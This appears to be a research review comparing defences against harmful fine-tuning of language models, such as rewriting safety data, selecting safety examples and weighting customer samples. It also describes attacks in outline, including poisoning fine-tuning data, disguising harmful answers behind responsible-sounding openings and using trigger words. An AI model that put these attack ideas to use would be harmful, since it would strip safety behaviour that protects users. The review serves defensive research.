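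The published D2D paper offers some support for this idea. It compares D2D with self-distillation, in which the model rewrites the training data in its own words, with no selection by perplexity. When Liu and colleagues used self-distillation during customization, it protected models from explicitly harmful samples about as well as D2D did at that stage, but it was clearly worse against the obedience samples.

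Another possible explanation is that additional training on clean answers, whatever their wording, might make a model's behaviour harder to shift. However, ordinary fine-tuning often has the opposite effect, as Qi and colleagues found with Alpaca. In *What's in Your "Safe" Data?* (2024), Luxi He, Mengzhou Xia and Peter Henderson search for the benign samples responsible by their resemblance to harmful examples, either in how the model represents them internally or in how they would change its weights.

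That work suggests a more specific explanation of how CTRL works. Liu and colleagues point out that harmful text tends to have high perplexity for a safety-trained model, so rewriting clean answers to lower their perplexity might remove whatever makes some of them damaging. CTRL would then protect a model partly by making the defender's own training less harmful. This is plausible, but Liu and colleagues didn't test it separately.

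The two selection rules may also be less opposed than they appear. In the introduction to the October 2024 version of D2D, Liu and colleagues write that they measured perplexity with a compromised model. Such a model assigns high perplexity to safe text, so D2D could have selected some of the same rewrites that CTRL would. Elsewhere in that version, however, they describe measuring perplexity with the model that needs protection, which has not yet been compromised when D2D is applied before any attack.

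Results for the rival defence, which deletes surprising samples, support the idea that a sample is more likely to be harmful if it surprises an intact model. In the February 2025 version, Liu and colleagues used this defence to remove half of the contaminated dataset, and the safety rate of Llama-3-8B under the explicitly harmful attack rose from 15.2% to 51.2%. Deleting a random half lowered it to 8.4%. Deleting surprising samples also worked slightly better than using D2D beforehand, which gave a safety rate of 44.6%. The published paper no longer includes this comparison.

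Perplexity is therefore a doubtful explanation for D2D. Safe wording is the best-supported explanation, and rewriting by a safety-trained model is the most likely factor in both methods. Perplexity may still help in choosing among rewrites, but neither paper shows that it does.

### Missing controls

The most useful missing control is training on the same amount of unrevised text. The undefended models in the D2D test received no earlier training, so the comparison can't separate the effect of rewriting from that of extra training. Liu and colleagues' CTRL paper describes its baseline only as pre-training "with and without CTRL", so the undefended models may have trained on the 2,000 original samples or skipped that stage.

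If the undefended models trained on the original samples, the comparison isolates the effect of rewriting fairly well. But 50 epochs of everyday data may have weakened their refusals before the attack began, and some of CTRL's apparent protection would then reflect that weakening. If the undefended models skipped this stage, the comparison has the same flaw as D2D's.

CTRL includes something close to this control, but for safety examples rather than everyday text. Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on safety examples, apparently in their original form, and then attacked it with explicitly harmful samples. The attack success rate was 56.9%, compared with 37.5% when the examples were rewritten with CTRL. For Llama-2-7B, rewriting reduced the rate from 67.7% to 48.5%. Rewriting thus seems to add some protection beyond what the content of the text provides. On Llama-3-8B, rewritten everyday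 text also did better than the original safety examples, at 43.1%, although most of that text has nothing to do with danger. However, the paper doesn't make clear whether the amounts of text were equal.

Liu and colleagues also don't report repeated training runs for either method. According to the appendix to the published D2D paper, each safety rate is a single value. With 2,500 test requests, the margin of error from the choice of requests is only about two percentage points, which is too small to explain a 29-point gain on Llama-3-8B. That margin doesn't include variation between training runs, such as from a different random seed, so small differences between models or between versions of the method could easily be noise.

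The attackers in these tests don't adapt to the defence. Liu and colleagues took their training settings from earlier work and didn't search for better ones. They also used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less computing power and trains only a small set of added weights. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model could instead train all its weights, try many settings (as Hossain and colleagues did), and keep whichever version was most harmful.

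A contributor who can only contaminate a dataset has fewer options, since somebody else chooses the training settings. But this attacker could still tailor harmful samples to the defence. For example, the answers could open with the same "helpful, responsible, and respectful" phrasing that D2D uses and then comply with the dangerous request. A model trained on enough of them might learn to pair responsible language with harmful content. Neither paper includes such an attack.

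No independent group appears to have published a replication of either method's results, although other researchers may have tested CTRL or D2D alongside their own defences. Liu and colleagues released code for both methods but withheld CTRL's harmful dataset for safety reasons, so an outside team would need its own harmful samples to repeat that attack.

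## Does it matter which safety examples a model is trained on?

CTRL and D2D mostly start from everyday questions and rewrite the answers. But many developers already have thousands of safety examples and could choose among them. They usually have to choose before they know who will customize the model or with what data. One selection method favours examples whose effect survives a simulated attack, and another favours examples that least resemble the customer's data. In the experiments so far, using either method made less difference than which dataset the examples came from.

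### A selector trained against a simulated attack

Liu, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Pharmacist*, train a selector that ranks safety examples by how useful they are. (This is a different group from the one behind CTRL and D2D.) Besides the examples to rank, the selector needs 200 dangerous requests, each with a safe answer and a harmful one. The requests with their safe answers serve as a validation set.

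Each safety example i has an adjustable number wᵢ. The selector turns these numbers into weights:

γᵢ(w) = exp(wᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ)

The weights always add up to 1, so one example's weight can rise only if the weight of others falls. If three examples have numbers of 1, 0 and 0, their weights are about 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21.

Finding the best weights is a problem on two levels:

- Outer level: choose w to minimize f( θ*(w) − α∇h(θ*(w)) )
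- Inner level: θ*(w) is the θ that minimizes Σᵢ γᵢ(w) gᵢ(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, gᵢ for the loss on safety example i, h for the loss on the harmful answers and f for the loss on the safe validation answers. The gradient ∇ measures how a loss changes with each parameter. At the inner level, the model trains on the weighted safety examples. Subtracting α∇h then simulates one harmful fine-tuning step of size α, because moving against the gradient of h makes harmful answers more likely. The outer level optimises the example weights so that safe answers are as likely as possible after that step.

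An exact solution would mean retraining the model every time the weights changed. Pharmacist instead repeats a short cycle:

1. Start from a fixed set of parameters, θ₀, which come from 200 steps of ordinary safety training.
2. Take one training step on a small batch of safety examples, counting each according to its weight.
3. Take one simulated harmful step from there.
4. Measure the loss on safe validation answers, and its gradient.
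5. Raise the weights of the examples that did most to lower this loss, reduce the others, and go back to θ₀.

The developer then keeps the highest-ranked examples and uses them for the real safety training.

This cycle relies on two approximations. The single step in the second stage replaces the whole inner level, so that θ*(w) ≈ θ₀ − η Σᵢ γᵢ(w)∇gᵢ(θ₀), where η is the learning rate. The other approximation concerns how the harmful gradient would itself change if the weights changed. Calculating this second-order term is very expensive, so Liu, Mu and colleagues treat it as a constant. The update then works out as:

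change in wᵢ ∝ (1 − α) × γᵢ × ∇f · (∇gᵢ − ḡ)

In this formula, ḡ is the weighted average of the examples' gradients, and the dot product measures how closely two directions agree. An example gains weight if training on it would do more to restore safe answers after the simulated attack than training on the average example would.

The approximations remove much of the original idea. The selector no longer computes how an example's effect interacts with the harmful step, which now only changes where the selector measures ∇f. In practice, Pharmacist selects examples that teach roughly the same thing as the 200 safe answers, as measured on a model slightly damaged by that step.

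### Selected examples against random ones

Liu, Mu and colleagues tested the method on the pretrained version of Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training. They trained it on safety examples from BeaverTails and then customized it on 1,000 samples for 20 epochs, or 2,000 gradient steps. Most of these samples were school maths problems, and up to 30% were harmful. On 1,000 dangerous requests, the resulting models had these harmful scores, in percent:

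| Safety examples | No harmful data | 5% harmful | 10% | 20% | 30% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 11,604 | 57.5 | 60.5 | 62.5 | 64.8 | 65.1 | 62.08 |
| 5,000 at random | 59.7 | 64.2 | 65.1 | 67.9 | 68.7 | 65.12 |
| 5,000 chosen by Pharmacist | 55.7 | 60.4 | 61.3 | 64.9 | 65.6 | 61.58 |

Pharmacist's selection was about 3.5 points better than a random one and roughly as good as the full dataset, with less than half the training time. But even the best model gave unsafe answers to more than half of the requests after customization on maths alone. Liu, Mu and colleagues measured harmfulness only after customization, so it isn't clear how safe the models were beforehand.

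In Liu, Mu and colleagues' other tests, training on all the examples was often safer. With 10% harmful data, Qwen2.5-7B had a harmful score of 57.6% after training on Pharmacist's selection and 54.1% after training on everything. The full dataset also did slightly better on Gemma-2-9B, and about two points better on Llama-2-7B when the customer's task was classifying news or film reviews instead of solving maths problems. They also combined the selection with four defences that change the safety training procedure itself. The selection did better than the full dataset with two of these defences and worse with the other two.

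Pharmacist beat a random selection of the same size in all of these comparisons. It seems a reasonable way to reduce the amount of training, but there is little sign that it makes a model safer than using all the available examples would.

Even the advantage over random selection depends on the settings. With 10% harmful data, the harmful score was 61.3% when the simulated harmful step had the default size of 0.1. Liu, Mu and colleagues also tried five other sizes, including zero, and the score ranged from 63.9% to 66.3%, about the same as the 65.1% for random examples. Changing the batch size in the inner step from ten to two, five or eight also raised the score to around 66%. With 1,000 test requests, each score has a margin of error of about three points, so some of the advantage at the default settings could be luck.

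The results for large steps look odd given the update formula. Its factor of (1 − α) is zero when α is 1, so the selector should learn nothing from the data, and negative when α is 5, so the selector should favour the least useful examples. Yet the harmful scores were 63.9% when α was 1 and 66.3% when α was 5, both within about a point of the score for random selection. If the code follows the formula, then even ranking the examples backwards hardly worsened the score.

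Liu, Mu and colleagues report that during the attack, the harmful score rose more slowly for the model trained on selected examples, and that after step 1,500 the model trained on random ones deteriorated faster. But they interpret the loss on harmful samples inconsistently. In the text, they take the Pharmacist model's lower loss as a sign of resistance, while in a figure caption they say that a higher loss means more resistance. The caption makes more sense, since a model that resists harmful samples should fit them less well.

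The test was also fairly narrow, because the safety examples, the harmful samples and the test requests all came from BeaverTails. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) likewise note that most experiments on defences that alter safety training use harmful data of a familiar kind. They add that harmful scores tend to rise under all of these defences as the share of harmful data grows.

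### A different dataset made a much bigger difference

Liu, Mu and colleagues repeated the Llama-2-7B test with RepNoise-Refusal, a set of 5,018 safety examples that they credit to Rosati and colleagues. It is less than half the size of the BeaverTails set. When they trained on all of it, the average harmful score was 25.92% instead of 62.08%. That 36-point improvement is about ten times the gain from using Pharmacist instead of random selection. Choosing 2,500 examples from the new dataset with Pharmacist gave an average of 25.88%, and choosing them at random gave 29.52%. A developer could therefore do far better by choosing at random from RepNoise-Refusal than by selecting carefully from BeaverTails.

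The better dataset kept the model safe through customization on clean data and helped when a small share of the samples were harmful, but it lost most of its effect when 300 of the 1,000 samples were harmful. With all 5,018 safety examples, the harmful score was 2.3% after customization on clean data, 19.1% with 10% harmful samples and 54.0% with 30%. The dataset's lead over BeaverTails shrank from 55 points to 11.

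Liu, Mu and colleagues don't explain the difference between the datasets, but the answers are a more likely cause than the questions. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2025) reports separate experiments that paired the BeaverTails questions with answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat, which typically open with a clear refusal. A Llama-2-7B model trained on about 7,700 of these pairs, along with ordinary conversations, had a harmful score of 3.33% before customization and 32.33% after customization on Alpaca. The two papers used different tests, but the BeaverTails questions are evidently good enough to teach a model to refuse.

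This also affects how to interpret Pharmacist's gains. The 200 safe answers that guide the selector apparently came from the same source as RepNoise-Refusal, so its choices from BeaverTails partly favoured examples that resembled the better dataset. A developer with enough of the better data could train on it instead.

The form of a safe answer can affect a model independently of its content. In an experiment in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), researchers trained models on safe answers that gave reasons without an explicit refusal, then repeated the training with "Thank you for asking!" added to the start of every answer. The phrase has nothing to do with safety, but the new models wrongly refused more harmless requests, probably because they had learned to associate the fixed opening with refusing. For the same reason, datasets full of similar refusals may teach refusal efficiently but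 also make a model refuse too much. The experiment did not test whether safety survives later fine-tuning.

*Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) presents a set of 2,400 examples intended to reduce the number of safety examples needed. Some of them teach the model not to refuse harmless requests. The researchers choose the safety examples with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features that people can interpret. They look for features that are active more often on safety data than on general text, and select examples that cover them. They aim to make training cheaper and reduce false refusals.

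A small safety dataset that makes a model safe at first may not keep it safe. Hsiung and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 random safety examples and got a harmful score of 21.67% before fine-tuning it on Alpaca and 56.33% after. With 5,000 examples, the scores were 6.67% and 41.33%. Going from 5,000 to the full dataset lowered the score before fine-tuning by only about three points, but the score after fine-tuning by nine. A developer who stopped adding examples once the model looked safe could miss most of the extra protection against later fine-tuning.

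Developers can also have a model generate its own safety examples, but the examples need checking. *GR-SAP* (2026) describes a procedure, meant for use during customization, in which a second model flags unsafe answers and the first model then receives the same request with an instruction to refuse it. In *GR-SAP*'s tests on four sets of requests, an average of 0.6% of answers from a version of OLMo 2 were unsafe, compared with 37.25% from a version of Mistral.

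### Safety examples that resemble the customer's data

Hsiung and colleagues propose that a model's refusals weaken more when the safety examples resemble the data later used to customize it. They posted the paper in June 2025 and published it at ACL, a language-processing conference, in July 2026.

The idea came from an experiment with harmless data. Hsiung and colleagues sorted Alpaca into 20 clusters by how Llama-2-7B-Chat represents each sample internally. They then fine-tuned the model on 100 samples from a cluster of requests for lists, such as tips for staying healthy. This damaged its safety 15.7% more than fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca samples that most resembled harmful data, which they found with the method of He, Xia and Henderson. They concluded that a model overfits when its training data is too uniform, adapting too narrowly to that data and losing other behaviour. They suspected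 that an overlap between safety data and customization data would have a similar effect.

To test this, they needed models whose safety training they controlled. They started from pretrained models and taught them to follow instructions with 52,000 ordinary conversations, mixed with safety examples. They chose the safety examples as follows:

1. Run every safety example and every customization sample through a chat model that has had no safety training.
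2. Record the model's internal state at the last token of each answer, which is a long list of numbers.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity between each safety example and every customization sample. This measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, with 1 meaning exactly the same.
4. Average the similarities for each safety example, and rank the examples.
5. Form one safety set from the top of the ranking, one from the bottom and one at random.

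The sets had either 1,000 or 5,000 examples, chosen from only 7,774. The most similar 5,000 and the least similar 5,000 must therefore have shared more than 2,200 examples, which makes any difference between them harder to see.

Hsiung and colleagues then customized each model on one of four datasets: the 100 list requests, 100 openly harmful samples from Qi and colleagues, Alpaca, or SAMSum, a set of 16,000 chat conversations with summaries. The two small datasets took only 25 gradient steps. For Llama-2-7B with 5,000 safety examples, the harmful scores, in percent, were:

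| Customization data | All safety examples | Most similar 5,000 | Random 5,000 | Least similar 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 3.33 | 7.00 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| List requests | 69.67 | 74.33 | 72.67 | 71.67 |
| Harmful samples | 64.00 | 67.00 | 66.67 | 69.67 |
| Alpaca | 32.33 | 44.67 | 41.33 | 39.67 |
| SAMSum | 29.67 | 39.00 | 36.67 | 35.67 |

Of the three models trained on 5,000 safety examples, the one given the least similar examples was the safest on three datasets but the least safe on openly harmful samples. That exception matters because it is the only one of the four tests that represents a straightforward attack. Training on all the safety examples worked better than training on any selection of them.

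The pattern is more convincing across all the models. Hsiung and colleagues also tested Llama-2-13B and two sizes of Gemma 2. Counting both sizes of safety set, they made 32 direct comparisons between similar and dissimilar examples, and the dissimilar ones gave a lower harmful score in 31. Most of the gaps are small enough that any one of them could be due to chance, but such a consistent result is unlikely to be. The abstract gives the largest reduction as 10.33 points, which matches the fall from 80.33% to 70.00% for Llama-2-13B on SAMSum, but some of the other gaps are larger, up to 20 points for the smaller Gemma model.

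Some of the models trained on dissimilar examples were safer from the start, so these figures don't establish that such examples make safety more durable. On Llama-2-13B, the initial harmful score was 16.67% with the 5,000 most similar examples and 10.33% with the least similar. Averaged over all four models and both sizes, the gap was about 4.5 points before customization and 6.0 points afterwards, so much of the advantage existed before customization. Similarity seems to cause a modest extra loss of safety, although scores near the top of the scale have less room to differ, which may hide part of the effect.

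One result on the larger Gemma model is hard to explain. After fine-tuning on the 100 harmful samples, the model's harmful score was about 90% if it had been trained on all the safety examples, but only 49% to 54% if it had been trained on 1,000. More safety data usually helped in these experiments, so results may vary a lot from one training run to the next.

### Why choosing dissimilar examples failed elsewhere

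Liu, Mu and colleagues tested the same idea under the name TaskVary and got a very different result. In their main experiment with Llama-2-7B, they chose the 5,000 BeaverTails examples least similar to the customer's maths problems. The average harmful score was 76.72%, compared with 65.12% for random examples. The method also did badly on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B.

TaskVary's scores hardly changed with the amount of harmful data, from 76.0% with none to 76.4% with 30%. This suggests that the selected examples never taught the model to refuse properly, because if it had learned to refuse and then unlearned it, more harmful samples should have made it worse. For comparison, a Llama-2-7B model that Hsiung and colleagues trained on harmful samples without any safety examples scored 75.33%, though on a different set of requests.

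The quality of the answers could explain this. Hsiung and colleagues took all their safe answers from one well-trained chat model, so even an odd selection would contain decent refusals. The original BeaverTails answers are probably more mixed, and those least like a worked maths solution may include many that are poor or hardly refuse. The results with RepNoise-Refusal support this explanation. TaskVary averaged 29.28% there, almost the same as the 29.52% for random examples, so choosing dissimilar examples neither helped nor hurt when the dataset was good.

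The two groups probably measured similarity differently as well. Hsiung and colleagues used the internal states of a chat model based on Llama 2. Liu, Mu and colleagues report that TaskVary's selection needed only 0.73 gigabytes of memory, while a model with 7 billion parameters normally takes about 14. They must have used a much smaller model or some other measure of similarity, either of which may have picked out quite different examples.

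Another difference is that Hsiung and colleagues mixed the safety examples with 52,000 ordinary conversations, while Liu, Mu and colleagues appear to have used safety examples alone. A model trained only on a narrow set of safety examples may depend more on which ones they are. Running both similarity measures on both datasets, with the same training, would show which of these differences matters.

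Even if dissimilar examples help, a developer can choose them only after seeing the customer's data. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that a fine-tuning service could keep several models with different safety training, and give each customer the one whose safety examples least resemble the uploaded dataset. This wouldn't work for an open-weight model, since its users choose their data after the release. Hsiung and colleagues also warn that if the safety examples are public, an attacker could pick similar data, so they recommend keeping the examples secret. They didn't test such an attack. On Llama-2-7B, fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful samples considerably weakened the model's safety whichever safety examples it had trained on.

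## Is it better to add the text during or after customization?

A provider that runs a customer's fine-tuning can mix safety examples into the customer's data, remove suspicious samples or give them less weight, or train the model again afterwards. In the available comparisons, these defences protected models far better than immunization, which is done before the customer's run. But unlike immunization, they all require the defender to control the fine-tuning.

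### The last training counts most

Liu and colleagues tried D2D's rewritten answers at each stage. To use them during customization, they mixed them into the contaminated dataset. To use them afterwards, they let the contaminated run finish and then fine-tuned the damaged model on rewritten answers alone. They also combined both with training beforehand. When explicitly harmful samples made up a tenth of the customization data, the safety rates were:

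| Defence | Llama-3-8B | Vicuna-13B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2% | 19.2% | 11.7% |
| Plain safety examples mixed in | 82.7% | 78.4% | 84.5% |
| D2D mixed in | 83.6% | 79.6% | 72.2% |
| D2D afterwards | 91.7% | 93.1% | 87.5% |
| D2D at all three stages | 99.2% | 98.3% | 96.5% |

When used only before customization, D2D left Llama-3-8B at 44.6%, about half of what it achieved at either later stage. Liu and colleagues summarize this as "The Latecomer Outperforms Early Starters" and again attribute it to the influence of the latest training. The order of the results fits this explanation. Harmful samples follow the rewritten text if it is added before customization and compete with it throughout the run if the developer mixes it in, but none follow it if it is added afterwards.

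This explanation also limits what a developer can conclude from the later results. If an attacker fine-tuned the repaired model again, the training that came after the first attack would come before the second, and there is little reason to expect it to hold up much better than D2D did when applied before an attack. Liu and colleagues didn't test a second attack.

The D2D abstract reports a rate of safe answers of up to 100%. This result comes from Llama-3-8B under the obedience attack, with rewritten text at all three stages. Liu and colleagues tested the model just after a round of protective training and didn't attack it afterwards, so the figure indicates how well a provider can repair a model that it still controls, rather than how well the text immunizes a model. Using all three stages also gave the model more rewritten text than using one, so some of the gain over a single stage may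 come from the larger amount.

The rewriting also may not matter much at these stages. When mixed into the customer's data, D2D's text did about a point better than plain safety examples on two of the models and 12 points worse on Mistral-7B. Liu and colleagues didn't try plain safety examples after customization, so the 91.7% could be due mostly to timing. D2D may still suit a business in a specialized field that has few safety examples, but a provider with plenty of them could probably just use those.

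### A few hundred safety examples

Mixing in safety examples is an older idea. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) showed in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* that a small number could make a large difference when a developer first teaches a model to follow instructions. They took 2,000 dangerous questions from a public Anthropic dataset and had GPT-3.5 Turbo rephrase them as instructions and write safe answers. They added 100 to 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, and trained two sizes of Meta's LLaMA and the Falcon model on the mixture.

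Without any safety examples, a LLaMA model gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially, which is the source of the often-repeated figure of about 3%. With 2,000, the model also refused many harmless requests. Models whose safety examples were phrased as questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied more often with dangerous instructions ("Write a guide to breaking into a house") than models whose safety examples were phrased as instructions.

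The 3% figure doesn't carry over to harmful fine-tuning. Bianchi and colleagues started from pretrained models with no safety training and used ordinary data from Alpaca, with no harmful samples deliberately added. Their few hundred safety examples supplied training the models lacked and didn't have to counteract a set of harmful examples. In Qi and colleagues' test, even adding as many safety examples as harmful ones didn't fully protect GPT-3.5 Turbo.

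Later work has confirmed that the right amount of safety data depends on the amount of harmful data. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, tested Lisa, a method that combines safety examples with the customer's data during customization. The harmful score of Llama-2-7B was 14.5% when 5% of the customer's samples were harmful, and 39.1% when 20% were. Hu and colleagues point out that Lisa has no way to reduce the influence of harmful samples, so the number of safety examples has to grow with the number of harmful ones. A provider doesn't know how many harmful samples a customer has uploaded, which is a good reason to inspect the samples themselves.

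### Learning which samples to trust

*SEAL* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024), published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, ranks the customer's samples by how well they fit with a trusted set of safe ones. Like Pharmacist, it gives each sample an adjustable weight and solves a two-level problem. Unlike Pharmacist, it ranks the customer's uploads rather than the provider's own safety examples, and it doesn't simulate an attack. It looks for the weights that make a model trained on the customer's weighted samples perform best on the trusted ones.

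The full version of the method trains two copies of the model side by side. The safety-aware copy trains on the trusted samples and the weighted customer samples, and the plain copy trains on the weighted customer samples alone. Leaving aside a scaling factor, the weight of sample i then changes like this:

change in wᵢ ∝ −(loss of sample i under the safety-aware copy − its loss under the plain copy)

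Suppose a sample with instructions for malware has a loss of 3.0 under the safety-aware copy and 0.5 under the plain copy. The gap of 2.5 suggests that learning this sample conflicts with learning the trusted ones, so its weight drops sharply. A maths solution with losses of 0.6 and 0.5 has a gap of only 0.1, so its weight drops very little. The provider then discards both copies and fine-tunes the original model on the highest-ranked samples.

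To save memory, Shen and colleagues left out the plain copy in most of their experiments. They assumed that a large enough model could fit every customer sample almost perfectly, so its loss would be close to zero. The ranking then depends only on the loss under the safety-aware copy, so a harmless but difficult sample can also lose weight.

Shen and colleagues tested SEAL on 90,000 ordinary samples mixed with 22,000 potentially unsafe ones, and kept 80% of the total. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers to dangerous requests with those of a model trained on all the samples. For Llama-3-8B, GPT-4 preferred the SEAL model's answers 69.3% of the time. The rate was 64.5% when they instead mixed in safety examples, as Bianchi and colleagues had done, and 56.3% when they kept a random 80%. Using SEAL and safety examples together gave 77.3%. These win rates don't measure how many answers were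 still harmful.

The test conditions favoured the method. The trusted samples came from the same public collection as the ordinary part of the customer's data, so SEAL could have done well by recognizing the collection rather than detecting harmful samples. The share of samples it kept also happened to match the share of ordinary samples almost exactly, which a real provider wouldn't know. In another test, on Merlinite-7B, Shen and colleagues kept only 20% of the samples. Selecting them with SEAL improved safety by about 14.5%, but selecting them at random improved it by 15.2%, so training on much less data was apparently enough to produce the improvement.

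### Weighting samples while the model trains

The Bayesian Data Scheduler, which Hu and colleagues introduced in October 2025, combines the ranking and the customization in one run. At every step, the model trains on a few safety examples and a few weighted customer samples. The scheduler then updates the weights:

change in wᵢ ∝ σᵢ × (L̄ − Lᵢ)

Here σᵢ is the sample's current share of the total weight, Lᵢ is its loss, and L̄ is the weighted average loss of all the customer's samples. Suppose three samples have equal weights and losses of 0.5, 0.7 and 3.0. The average is 1.4, so the first two gain weight and the third loses it. Because the model keeps training on safety examples, its loss on harmful answers stays high, and those answers keep losing weight.

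Comparing each sample with the average was important. Hu and colleagues also tried two versions in which every weight could fall at once. In the first, the harmful score rose from 1.2% to 16.7%. In the second, the model had zero accuracy on the customer's task because it had learned effectively nothing from the customer's data.

Hu and colleagues use a Bayesian method. They treat the weights and the model's parameters as unknown and estimate which values are probable given the safety examples and the customer's data. They add a little random noise to each update so that the run approximates a draw from that probability distribution. Apart from the noise and an assumption about likely values, the update is nearly the same as in SEAL's memory-saving version. The main difference is that SEAL uses the weights to choose samples for a second run, while the scheduler uses them throughout the run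 and the customer gets the resulting model.

Hu and colleagues compared the scheduler with Booster, an immunization method that simulates harmful fine-tuning during safety training. This is close to a direct contest between protecting a model beforehand and protecting it during the run. They customized Llama-2-7B on 1,000 samples, mostly film reviews to classify, and measured these harmful scores:

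| Share of harmful samples | Ordinary safety training beforehand | Booster beforehand | Scheduler during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 21.9% | 4.8% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 33.7% | 8.3% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 61.7% | 25.5% | 1.3% |

When 90% of the samples were harmful, Booster scored 75.9% and the scheduler scored 1.5%. The scheduler also kept the score below 2% when the harmful samples and safety examples came from different datasets, and when each sample told the model to take on a new identity. When 10% of the data was harmful, it needed only 100 safety examples to reach 1.7%.

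Most of this advantage comes from including safety examples in the run. With 30% harmful samples, mixing in safety examples without weighting gave a harmful score of 11.2%, compared with 40.6% for Booster, a sophisticated immunization method. Weighting the samples without safety examples gave 78.1%, because the model had no standard for distinguishing harmful answers. Combining safety examples with weighting lowered the score to 1.2%.

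Weighting also did better than a simple filter. Hu and colleagues tested a filter that removed the samples a language model judged harmful. When 10% of the samples were harmful, filtering gave a harmful score of 35.2%, about the same as doing nothing. Removing good samples by mistake also lowered accuracy somewhat on the customer's task. Weighting can reduce a sample's influence without removing it, so its mistakes can be partial.

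### Ordinary samples that weaken refusals

Screening can miss harmful data that looks harmless. Some samples also weaken a model's refusals without containing anything harmful, and a toxicity filter isn't designed to find them. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, published at EMNLP in 2025, look for such samples in the model's internal states. Their method has two parts, the first of which finds the layer of the network that most affects refusals:

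1. Collect harmless requests that the model tends to refuse by mistake, since small changes to the model easily tip these answers either way.
2. Strengthen and weaken the parameters of one layer at a time by 10% or 20%, and count the refusals.
3. Choose the layer where this changes the count most. In Llama-3-8B it was layer 13.

The second part scores the customer's samples. Li and colleagues take a set of dangerous requests and record the chosen layer's internal state for each one, once with a refusal and once with a harmful answer. They average each group to get a typical safe state and a typical unsafe state. A sample's score is its cosine similarity to the unsafe state minus its similarity to the safe one, and the provider removes the samples with the highest scores.

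The scores identified damaging samples very well. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 3.5% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard safety test. Fine-tuning on 1,000 random samples from Alpaca raised this rate to 18.5%, and fine-tuning on the 1,000 samples with the highest scores raised it to 39.0%. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 with the lowest scores reduced it to zero.

Removing the damaging samples helped much less than this contrast suggests. Li and colleagues took 10,000 samples of programming, medical or mathematical data, removed the 2,000 with the highest scores and fine-tuned three models on the rest. This lowered the attack success rate by zero to six percentage points compared with removing 2,000 samples at random. The rate was 31.5% instead of 37.5% for Qwen2.5-7B on programming data, but 14.5% with either method for Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics. Li and colleagues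 acknowledge that filtering data can't fully prevent the loss of safety. SEAL was less consistent in the same tests. For Llama-3.1-8B on medical data, the attack success rate was 18.0% after removing the samples SEAL ranked lowest, compared with 11.0% after random removal.

A simpler signal is how hard each sample pushes the model. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, measure this by the size of the sample's gradient. For every batch, their method does the following:

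1. Calculate each sample's loss, and drop samples more than one standard deviation from the average.
2. Calculate the size of the gradient for the samples that remain.
3. Train on the samples closest to the median, up to a fifth of the original batch.

They fine-tuned models on four harmless datasets, one after another: general instructions, school maths, medical questions and reading comprehension. Averaged over the four stages and three runs, the attack success rate for Qwen2.5-7B was 36.7% with all the data, 31.1% with a random selection and 10.2% with samples with moderate gradients. Limiting the size of every training step, a common way to keep training stable, gave 31.2%, so the choice of samples seems to matter, not just the step size.

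Training on the samples with the smallest gradients was safer still, at 8.4%, but the model learned slightly less about its tasks. None of the four datasets contained deliberately harmful samples, so these results apply only to benign fine-tuning. The method would also keep up to a fifth of an entirely harmful dataset, because it compares samples only with others in the same batch.

The two groups disagree about which harmless samples are dangerous. In Dolly, a general instruction dataset, Bach and colleagues found that the samples with large gradients had very short answers, averaging 11.5 tokens. Many were classification tasks, where a model used to writing full replies has to give a word or two. The samples with the smallest gradients had answers of about 200 tokens. Li and colleagues found nearly the opposite. For Llama-3.1-8B, the 1,000 riskiest samples in Alpaca averaged 349 tokens,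 compared with 138 across the whole dataset, and most were lists of points. They report a similar pattern in their other datasets, including Dolly.

A provider using one method could therefore remove exactly the samples that the other would keep. Both findings may be right, since one method measures how much a sample changes the model and the other measures whether it resembles a harmful answer. There is probably more than one way to weaken a model's refusals. Researchers would need to run both methods on the same data and models to find out whether they catch different problems or whether one mostly detects answer length.

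### Inoculation prompting

In inoculation prompting, a technique from 2025, the developer keeps the undesirable samples in the dataset but adds to their requests an instruction that openly asks for the undesirable behaviour. For example, if the answers in a programming dataset contain security flaws, the added instruction might tell the model to write insecure code. The instruction is absent in normal use.

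The loss formula suggests that this could help because the instruction already makes a flawed answer more likely, so the sample produces a smaller loss and changes the model less. What the model does learn is also more likely to stay tied to the instruction. It learns to write insecure code when someone asks for it, and is less likely to become careless in general.

This seems best suited to bad habits that a model will readily display on request. A safety-trained model tends to refuse a dangerous request even when an instruction tells it to comply, so the harmful answer would still be surprising, and the instruction would probably do less to reduce the effect of training on it. The developer also has to know which samples are undesirable. Adding the instruction to every sample avoids this, but the model might then link the useful part of the customer's data to the instruction too.

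Another risk is that someone will put the instruction back. Qi and colleagues' trigger words worked similarly, though for the opposite purpose, and anyone who knew them could still elicit the harmful behaviour. A provider that hosts the model can block such an instruction, at least in its obvious forms, but nobody can block it once people have the weights.

### Who can use these defences

A fine-tuning service or a business that trains its own model on text from many contributors can use any of these methods. For either, the evidence favours mixing in safety examples during fine-tuning, weighting the customer's samples if possible, and perhaps training on safety examples again at the end, with immunization as at most an additional safeguard.

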